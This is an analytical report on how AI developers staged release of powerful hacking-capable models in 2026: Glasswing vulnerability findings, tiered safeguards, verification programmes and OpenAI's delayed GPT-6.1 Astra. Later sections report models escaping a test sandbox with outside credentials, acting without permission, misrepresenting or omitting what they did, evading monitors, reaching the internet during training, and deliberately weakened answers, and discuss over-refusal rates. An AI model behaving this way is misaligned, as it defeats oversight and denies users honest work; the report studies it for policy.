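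Anthropic itself also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the scans had found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, tried to reproduce 1,752 of these and rated their severity again. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic applied the second percentage to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 were high or critical. That estimate is reasonable only if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones.

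Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that maintainers rated fewer flaws as serious than Claude did. Among published findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they can recognise when a flaw looks dangerous but attackers could never reach it. They may also have reasons to play down faults in their own work. But the outside firms also downgraded many findings, so the model's own ratings are a poor basis for claims about danger.

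Many details remain private until maintainers have had time to fix the flaws. Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that this forces the public to take Anthropic at its word. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the full details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the code and check whether it matches. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the code, but not that the flaw is serious.

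### Finding, fixing and installing

After the model finds a flaw in an open-source project, somebody checks that it is real and tells the maintainer, who writes and releases a fix. Every user then has to install the fix. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and Anthropic's update recorded the counts for May, which the table compares with the latest ones from Anthropic (2026).

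| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

These counts cover flaws of every severity, including some found by Claude models other than Mythos Preview. They don't include the flaws that partners found in their own products.

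Checking the possible flaws was the first bottleneck. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 and confirmed 6,009 as real, or 94.2%. But that rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers probably won't fix, so it overstates how many reports were useful. Anthropic sent maintainers 1,862 findings after outside review and another 3,225 without it, sometimes because maintainers had asked for all the findings.

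Sending unchecked reports gets information to maintainers sooner but leaves them to sort it. Stenberg, the curl maintainer, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of those, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Curl is only one project, and its results may be worse than average because people have already searched it for flaws many times.

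Maintainers then have to write the fixes, and in May some asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time. Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure probably covers only patched flaws. Of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, 455 were still unpatched. Anthropic said one reason so few had been patched was that the 90-day disclosure period had only just begun.

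By November that explanation was weaker, because many of the flaws reported in May were well past 90 days. Some fixes go uncounted because maintainers release them without a public notice. But Infosecurity Magazine reported that Garrity could find only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, compared with 629 on the company's dashboard. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some totals in November after discovering that it had reported many flaws more than once. The exact counts are uncertain, but by either count of fixes, most reported flaws remained unpatched.

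Organisations that fix their own code move much faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer elsewhere to accept a report. Anthropic reported in its May update that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A developer choosing recipients should therefore consider who can change the code as well as who can search it for flaws. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI and five other organisations to help open-source maintainers sort reports and fix flaws.

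A fix protects users only after they install it. For example, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that Java4Shell, a flaw that researchers disclosed in November 2026, is in Java itself, the system that runs programs written in Java, so users have to replace every installed copy. Many copies are inside packaged applications, and tools that look for outdated libraries don't find them.

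The number of fixes adds to the delay. Hackaday reported that Microsoft released nearly 1,100 in its November update, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Software companies have begun to release fixes more often. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). But customers still have to test the updates, and a bad one can break a working system. An April update to Windows Server left some machines restarting repeatedly.

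Attackers can use this time to turn a newly released fix into a working attack. At least one group no longer needs a person to do this, according to Google research described in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). A programme that produces thousands of fixes could therefore leave users who are slow to update worse off for a while, even though it makes the software safer for everyone who updates.

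However, most flaws never lead to a known attack. Of about 95,000 entries added to the public catalogue of software flaws in 2026, only around 200 had reached the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit by mid-November. The list misses undetected attacks, but the gap is large enough that quickly writing and installing fixes for the few flaws attackers will exploit could matter more than doubling the number of flaws found.

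### The chance of a real head start

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender deploys protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release:

$$P = \frac{m}{m+s}\left(1-e^{-(m+s)t}\right)$$

Here m is the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, s is the adversaries' substitute rate, and t is the length of the window in years.

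The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defender finishes before the adversaries if the race has no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished before the window closes. Multiplying them gives the chance that the defender finishes first and in time. With Commey's illustrative deployment rate of 2.5 a year, an average wait of about five months, the formula gives these results:

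| Length of the window | Adversaries need about 13 months on average (s = 0.95) | Adversaries need 4 months on average (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1 year | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| No public release | 0.72 | 0.45 |

A longer window gives defenders more time, which helps most when the window is short and adversaries are slow. Going from three months to a year raises the chance from 0.42 to 0.70 in the slower case, but only from 0.34 to 0.45 in the faster one. The chance can't exceed m/(m + s) at any window length, because waiting doesn't stop adversaries from finding another model.

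Faster deployment can raise defenders' chances more than any extension of the window. If defenders double their rate to 5 a year, their chance in a three-month window rises to 0.65 against the slower adversaries and 0.54 against the faster ones. At the original rate, they could not reach 0.54 against the faster adversaries in a window of any length. A developer that has already held a model back for six months may therefore gain more by paying for repairs than by waiting another six.

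The faster adversaries may be more realistic. If attackers have to wait for an open-weight model, AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to a rate of about 1.7 to 3 a year. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which corresponds to a rate of 1 to 2 a year. The rate for attackers might be lower, because those companies could still use safeguards to stop attackers from using their models.

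The deployment rate of 2.5 looks optimistic for open-source software. Between 22 May and 2 November (0.45 of a year), maintainers patched another 532 flaws, while the backlog of reported flaws awaiting a patch grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500. If the backlog stayed between those levels, the patching rate was between 0.3 and 0.8 a year. With a rate of 0.5, the chance of a head start in a one-year window is 0.26 against the slower adversaries and 0.14 against the faster ones.

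This estimate is rough. Some reports don't describe real flaws and will never lead to a patch, and some patches go uncounted, so the true rate for real flaws is probably higher. But the formula uses the rate at which people install protection, which is lower than the rate at which maintainers release it. Partners repairing their own products should fix flaws at a higher rate than volunteers. Anthropic has not published how many of their 10,000 serious flaws the partners have fixed, which would be the most useful number for judging the programme.

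The formula describes one representative defender with one protection to deploy. A company with 400 serious flaws and a 0.70 chance of fixing each in time would still expect to have 120 unfixed when the head start ended. The formula also assumes that the protection works and that no member leaks its access. Commey therefore recommends tying the length of the head start to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a number of months. The milestones need a time limit, because members who are slow to patch could otherwise keep everyone else waiting while adversaries catch up.

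### The comparison with disclosing software flaws

Security researchers have long given software makers a similar head start. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after a deadline, usually 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) follows this practice. A maker that is close to a fix can ask for 14 more days. For a critical flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the target is 7 days. Once a fix is available, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

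Arora, Telang and Xu studied how long people who find a flaw should wait before disclosing it to serve society best. A longer delay gives the maker more time to write a fix, but it also gives someone else more time to find the same flaw while users know nothing about it. Commey points out that giving defenders access first involves the same tradeoff. A longer window gives the selected defenders more time to work, but it also gives adversaries more time to find a substitute for the withheld model.

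The comparison suggests shorter delays when different people often find the same flaw independently, and AI seems to be making that more common. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers securely, has seen several cases in which a researcher independently found a flaw that an AI tool had already identified. It now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. An attacker may already know about a flaw that has been in Anthropic's queue for months.

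But a disclosure deadline puts pressure on the company that can fix a particular flaw, while announcing that a model will be released in 90 days puts pressure on every software maker, including those that never had access and can't tell what the model would find in their code. Some will miss the deadline through no fault of their own, leaving their users exposed to attacks.

In ordinary disclosure, a fix also removes the danger for users who install it. No set of fixes makes a powerful hacking model harmless, because programmers keep writing code with new flaws and the model's users may find flaws that the selected defenders missed. A developer that waited until the defenders had repaired everything would never release the model.

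Finally, the developer can disclose the flaws without releasing the model that found them. Users need to know that a fix exists, and sometimes how attackers could exploit the flaw, but they don't need Mythos Preview to install an update. A 90-day limit for disclosing individual flaws is therefore a poor reason to restrict access to the model for the same period. The length of the restriction should depend on how soon attackers will have a substitute and how good the model's safeguards are.

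### Coverage, leaks and publicity

Project Glasswing had about 200 members or invited members by June 2026, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Members' products protect many outsiders, but they don't protect the software that those outsiders write themselves. This gap was part of the complaint from excluded banks. If members' repairs covered half of the systems at risk, and each repair had a 0.70 chance of arriving in time, only about 35% of all the systems at risk would be repaired in time.

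Access also doesn't guarantee that members will find the flaws attackers exploit. Broadcom had been a launch partner since April, but by early September a group with suspected links to China had begun exploiting an unknown flaw in Broadcom's VMware vCenter software, more than two months before the company released a fix. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and nobody has published whether Broadcom used the model on vCenter. But the case shows that attackers may already have a flaw before the head start begins.

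Adding members improves coverage but creates more ways for access to leak. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, for example through a stolen password. With 50 members, there would be about 0.5 leaks a year. With 200, there would be about 2, which would raise the adversaries' substitute rate from 0.95 to 2.95. That is almost the same as the faster case in the table, where even a year-long window gives defenders a 0.45 chance.

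The 1% figure is invented. A leak from a hosted model does less damage than the arrival of an open-weight substitute, because the host can close the account once it notices the leak. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor their use. This monitoring makes it safer to admit more members.

Findings can also leak. In October and November 2026, details of two serious flaws, one in PHP and one in Java, leaked before the security firm Calif planned to disclose them. PHP's developers had to rush out a release, and fixes for Java appeared the same afternoon that Calif announced the leak. In both cases, maintainers had fixes ready to publish. A leaked list of Glasswing findings would be much worse, because most of the reported open-source flaws have no patch yet.

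Anthropic's plans leaked before the programme began, when a mistake in the company's publishing system made a draft blog post about Mythos public, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, Anthropic warned of coming models whose ability to exploit flaws would far outpace defenders' efforts. Attackers who read the draft or the official announcement learned that old, heavily tested software still contained serious flaws and that they had limited time to exploit them. They could start searching for such flaws with the models already on sale.

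The publicity helped defenders too. Anthropic's May update says that Project Glasswing led many organisations outside it to search their own code with publicly available models. They would have had less reason to do this if the company had kept quiet. But defenders could have responded to the warning without a list of members, and publishing the list showed attackers whose accounts were worth stealing. Some partners had raised this danger when they asked for confidentiality.

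## Releasing widely with the riskiest uses blocked

Project Glasswing excluded non-members, including those who wanted Claude Mythos Preview for work unrelated to hacking. A developer can serve those people by selling the model to everyone and blocking only the uses that worry it most. It can then remove some of the blocks for users it has checked. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September.

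### The same model at two levels

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anybody can use Fable, but classifiers (separate AI systems trained to recognise certain kinds of request) screen what people ask it. If a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, which Axios said lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic argued that customers would much prefer an answer from Opus to a refusal.

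The first classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic set them strictly, so Fable 5 handed over most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which answered hacking requests itself. Anthropic has since narrowed what Fable hands over and widened access to Mythos. The later rows of the table draw on Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

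| Version | Main requests that Fable hands to a weaker model | Who can use Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (June 2026) | Hacking, most biology and chemistry, suspected distillation | Project Glasswing members |
| 5.1 (September 2026) | Penetration testing, writing exploits, searching compiled programs for flaws, life-science research and development | At first, a set of American organisations |
| 5.2 (November 2026) | High-risk hacking tasks such as penetration testing and writing exploits, most biology research | Users who pass one of two verification programmes |

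Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. A small security firm that passes the checks therefore pays no extra for the less restricted version.

### What the public version gives up

Anthropic has published scores for both versions on two general tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes this 0.7-point gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. A gap that small could also be chance, since the test's standard error was about 4 points when Anthropic ran it on the previous version.

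These averages show that most programmers and scientists lose little by using Fable. They are almost no help in estimating how much is lost by a penetration tester, whose main work Fable routes to a weaker model.

That tester might care more about another of Anthropic's tests, in which a model tries to rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. In a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos scored 85.1% and Opus scored 82.6%. On these two tests, an unblocked Opus 5.5 is nearly as good as Mythos. If Anthropic sold Opus 5.5 without safeguards, it would undo much of what Fable's blocks achieve, so it has to guard its cheaper models too. Mythos may still have a larger advantage on the hardest flaws. A security firm that Anthropic did not name said that every other frontier model it tried had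 missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

### Deciding what to block

A developer can't simply block dangerous topics in biology, because some legitimate research involves them too. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and adds that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

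Anthropic therefore blocks requests that are clearly harmful, requests that could serve harmful or harmless purposes, and a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless. In June, that margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Biologists would have had to wait under either plan, so the broad block left them little worse off than a delay would have, and programmers and office workers got the model sooner. This argument only works if the developer later narrows the block, because otherwise biologists lose the model permanently.

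Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could then explain laboratory results to patients and help doctors with clinical questions. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists remained largely unable to use Fable for their work.

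Since version 5.1, Anthropic has allowed Fable to search for software flaws but not write exploits for them. This lets many more defenders check their own code. It also helps attackers find flaws, though they have to write the exploits some other way. Anthropic still blocked searches of compiled programs in version 5.1, perhaps because a company usually has the original code of its own software, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. The ban on writing exploits gets in the way of honest work, since a security team may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw matters.

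Anthropic also restricted help with building advanced AI, because it worried about speeding up AI development. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to such requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the hacking and biology filters frustrating but defensible, partly because users are notified when they trigger. It objected much more strongly to the safeguards on AI development. A researcher who gets a weakened answer without a warning may blame the method being tested or publish a wrong result. Openly passing the request to another model avoids that harm.

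With version 5.2, Anthropic instead limited gains in some of these abilities during training, including designing language models and speeding up the chips that run them. It reported that these skills stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5 and that general programming did not suffer. This kind of limit needs no classifier and produces no false alarms, but it also applies to vetted users.

### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

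OpenAI faced the same choice with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. It began giving the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that subscribers on ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would get access over the following days, as would developers using its API or the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and plans to admit more users and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

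OpenAI had already used a separate model for this purpose, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it limited to verified defenders in April 2026, according to AppSec Santa (2026). Anthropic's published comparison includes a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% on a hacking test where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. But each company's score comes from a different set of tasks, so the scores can't be used to rank the models.

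A plan to widen access helps a hospital's security team only if the team can find out whether it qualifies and how long a decision will take. In October, Anthropic published who qualifies for its own programme and how long decisions take.

### Checking who the users are

The Cyber Verification Program originally had a single level of access. In July, according to Anthropic, it was free and covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the October version, which includes Mythos and has three tiers.

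| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Number of users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
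| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires more. A company's own testing team must document the company's security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show certificates or past work. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify if it has existed for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. Rules designed for large firms would otherwise exclude many of the people who protect small companies.

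These checks can confirm who someone is and whether they have done such work before, but not what they will do next. Someone with a certificate can still be a criminal. The checks are mainly useful because they let developers link misuse to a named person.

A thief can avoid that problem by taking over a verified account, so Anthropic also sets rules for account security. Defense Access requires a second login step, and the organisation must replace its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

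Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers send their own prompts. Such products could let one approved firm pass its access on to thousands of people Anthropic has not approved.

The developer can also limit what the model is used for instead of who can use it. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests fixes for a person to review. That may be enough for a team that only wants to repair its own software.

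A separate programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life-science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic built it with the US government and was enrolling the first participants in August, when it still limited other biologists and chemists to its Opus models. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through the programme. Each programme loosens the safeguards in only one field, so a verified penetration tester who asks about virology is blocked like any unverified user.

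OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to institutions rather than individuals. They must already have service agreements with OpenAI, which checks their biosafety and security controls before granting access to certain organisations. A university with a biosafety committee is easier to check than a lone researcher, but a scientist at a new company may have no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

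### Legitimate work that the filters refuse

When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some of those sessions were attempts at misuse, so the rate of false refusals was lower still, but most were probably harmless. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million sessions are malicious, and that the safeguards trigger in 50,000 sessions, including 950 of the malicious ones. The safeguards would catch 95% of the misuse, but about 98% of the sessions they interrupted would be legitimate.

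Blocks also affect some users much more than others, which the average doesn't show. Most customers never see a block, while someone who works in virology may be blocked repeatedly throughout the day.

Anthropic has published several reductions since then:

- The August update cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.
- Version 5.1 cut interventions by the hacking safeguards by about 60% per session for users of Claude Code.
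- In early testing, version 5.2 cut hacking blocks by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

If these figures are comparable, Fable now blocks about 16% as many hacking requests as it did at launch (0.4 × 0.4) and about 9% as many biology requests (0.15 × 0.6). These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and users may have stopped asking questions they expected Fable to block. Part of the reduction also comes from Anthropic's decision to let people use Fable 5.1 to search for flaws, and that part isn't evidence that its classifiers got better at telling honest requests from dishonest ones.

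A drop in blocks could also mean a classifier misses more misuse. Anthropic says version 5.2's safeguards are as robust as version 5.1's, but there is less published evidence on misuse than on blocks. In one outside partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about planning attacks, writing exploits or evading defences. Anthropic also reported that its current techniques against distillation cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. No safeguard stops every determined attempt to bypass it, so Anthropic aims to make such attempts slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Counts of confirmed attackers stopped, and of attackers discovered only afterwards, would be much better evidence of whether this works.

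Some critics think the harm to legitimate users outweighs the protection. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist wrote that safeguards like those on Fable 5 at launch would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also argued that Anthropic had made strong claims about biological danger with little public evidence, and that such claims could lead governments to restrict useful research. The August update addressed much of the complaint about health and coursework but not the one about evidence, and drug developers still need an access programme to get the full model.

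Safeguards also wrongly block approved users. Anthropic (2026) told one customer by e-mail that approved users can report a block through a form, and that staff will review the report and use it to refine the safeguards. AppSec Santa describes one quick approval, for a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved in the afternoon. But that is a single favourable case, and even the two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for somebody responding to an attack, as Hugging Face was in July. Security teams should therefore apply before they need access, and developers could offer an emergency route for organisations they have already identified.

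### Records, and when to revoke access

An attacker can split a job into many small requests that each look innocent. Anthropic looks for such patterns in the data it keeps for 30 days by default. This retention rule has covered Fable as well as Mythos since June. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

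Some businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data, and a bank or a hospital may have good reasons to want one. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers. The system keeps prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud storage and runs automated monitoring there. By default, the customer's staff review anything the monitoring flags. In November the system was still in a private test with customers including Stripe and Salesforce, and eligible customers could use the models without data retention in the meantime. The system should protect well against a stolen account or a rogue employee, but it is weaker against a company whose managers are misusing the model, because they would be reviewing their own conduct.

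Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a verified user's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. At every tier, it forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Even approved users cannot use the model to write ransomware.

Cutting off a whole organisation can do harm, particularly if its staff are responding to an attack. Because administrators assign access to separate groups of users, a developer could first suspend the group with the suspicious activity, and remove the organisation only if it finds that the organisation deliberately misused the model or ignored the security rules. If the cause was a stolen password, the developer should suspend access immediately and restore it quickly.

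Vetting users does little to stop a model from breaking rules on its own. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But version 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in real use. Even an honest penetration tester who uses a model without safeguards therefore needs firm limits on what it can reach.

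### Excluding users by country

Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, while it worked with the US government on admitting others at home and abroad. Such a rule is easy to apply because a developer can look up where a company is registered. But it is a poor test of intent, since it could admit an American company set up by a foreign intelligence service and would exclude a Portuguese hospital whatever its plans for the model.

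Excluding a country makes most sense where the law requires it, or where the developer can't check identities or expects the government to demand access from local firms. Elsewhere, a developer could admit institutions that are easy to identify, such as national cyber-defence agencies, even before it can check ordinary applicants. Excluded countries lose less if they can still use the public version. In June 2026 they lost that too, when an American order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch.

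### Open weights

Nearly all of these controls stop working once the developer publishes the weights, and skilled users can remove any refusals it trained into the model.

A developer has to judge an open release by what the model could do after people modify it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July, a few days before the planned release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it. He said OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back once it released them. OpenAI published the models on 5 August, about three weeks late.

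*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test behind the decision. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss further, as a well-equipped attacker would, to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security challenges. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both fields. It may have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier by much.

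The test was a good use of a delay, because its result could have changed the decision and OpenAI could not have acted on it after release. It also estimated marginal risk directly, since it compared the altered model with models people could already download. But it shows only what OpenAI's researchers achieved with 2025 methods. The weights will still be available later, so someone may get more capability out of them with newer methods.

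A developer can also offer a model on its own servers before it publishes the weights, as Stability AI intended with Stable Diffusion before the leak. This lets the developer see how people misuse the model while it can still cancel the open release. The preview needs to run with only the safeguards that will come with the weights, because server filters that catch most of the misuse would make the open version look safer than it is.

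Even removable safeguards can be worth including, because they deter casual misuse, though at some cost to legitimate users. In the simplest version of the calculation in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, including them reduces harm if

$$\delta m > f v$$

Here m is the harm that casual misusers would do each year without the safeguards, and δ is the share of that harm the safeguards deter. The harm that defenders would prevent each year with an unrestricted model is v, and f is the share of that protection lost because the model refuses legitimate work. The formula leaves out skilled attackers because they remove the safeguards.

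With Commey's illustrative values, the safeguards prevent 62% of the harm from casual misuse (δ = 0.62) but also remove 13% of the protection defenders get from the model (f = 0.13). The safeguards therefore help if casual misuse would do more than about 21% as much harm as defenders prevent. Suppose defenders would prevent $300 million of damage a year without the safeguards. The safeguards would reduce that by $39 million. If casual misusers would do $100 million of damage a year, the safeguards would prevent $62 million of it and be worth including. If they would do only $50 million, the safeguards would prevent $31 million of it, and total damage would be $8 million higher than without them.

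Both shares fall after release once somebody uploads a copy without the safeguards. Casual misusers can download that copy without needing any skill, which lowers δ. Defenders can download it too, which lowers f, though a hospital may not trust an altered file from a stranger. The developer can estimate both shares before release by giving some testers the model with its safeguards and others the model without them. It can then compare how far people with little skill in each group get with harmful tasks, and how much legitimate security work each group completes.

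## Settling a dispute inside the company

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company announced it was holding the model back because of concerns its own researchers had raised. OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day, and Anthropic had just released a competing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The case is good evidence that staff objections can stop a launch even when the company has strong commercial reasons to go ahead.

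### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's tests found two main problems with the model's conduct, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The model took actions and used outside tools without asking the user for permission, and it obscured or misrepresented what it had done more often than earlier models did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks. This may partly explain the problems, because a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle has more chances to get around a restriction.

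OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November with a system card, a document in which a developer reports its safety tests. The table compares OpenAI's complaints about GPT-6.1 with the card's summary, which thezvi quotes.

| Conduct | GPT-6.1 Astra, held back | GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within its authority | Acted without permission | About the same on most alignment tests, especially those of long tasks with tools |
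| Reporting its work honestly | Misrepresented its actions more often than earlier models | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Not among the stated reasons | Got worse in testing, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| Recognising tests | Not among the stated reasons | More signs that it knew it was being tested |
| Showing its reasoning to monitors | Not among the stated reasons | Better at evading monitors in some tests |

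The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, which was already on sale, not with the cancelled GPT-6.1. A result of "about the same" could therefore mean that OpenAI fixed most of what had gone wrong in GPT-6.1 and returned to GPT-6's level. That would be a reasonable standard for an upgrade, since customers would be no worse off. But GPT-6.2 did worse than GPT-6 on one measure of honest reporting, the subject of half the original complaint. Jain said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", but without a published score for that bar, outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 met it.

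thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve and the challenge grows. The argument is plausible. If people trust a better model with longer tasks and more accounts, the same rate of misconduct does more damage. The greater awareness of tests also makes the unchanged scores less reassuring.

Customers did gain from the release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A developer can reasonably accept slightly worse results on some safety measures for a gain like that if other safeguards make up for them. OpenAI limited the version with fewer hacking refusals to a smaller group of approved users. Such a decision is easier to defend when the developer wrote down, before seeing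 the results, which measures may get worse and by how much.

### What OpenAI now requires

The day after the launch, OpenAI published a statement on how it manages risk from training to release. The company had begun to require safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must also pass one safety review before internal deployment and another before release to outside users. OpenAI expects these requirements to slow its releases.

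A safety case puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to release the model. That team has to show that the model is safe enough, and a worried researcher only has to find a flaw in the argument instead of showing that the model is dangerous. This favours caution, which is sensible for a new model with unfamiliar faults, but it could delay a harmless model for a long time if nobody has decided how much evidence is enough.

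The statement gives a weaker guarantee about who checks the decision. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Because the wording is "may", someone other than the panel can choose which decisions it reviews. A staff dispute would be a good reason to make that review automatic.

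OpenAI has shown it can stop work while it looks into a problem. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in a network setting and got limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system so that it can find weaknesses first.

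### The dispute of November 2026

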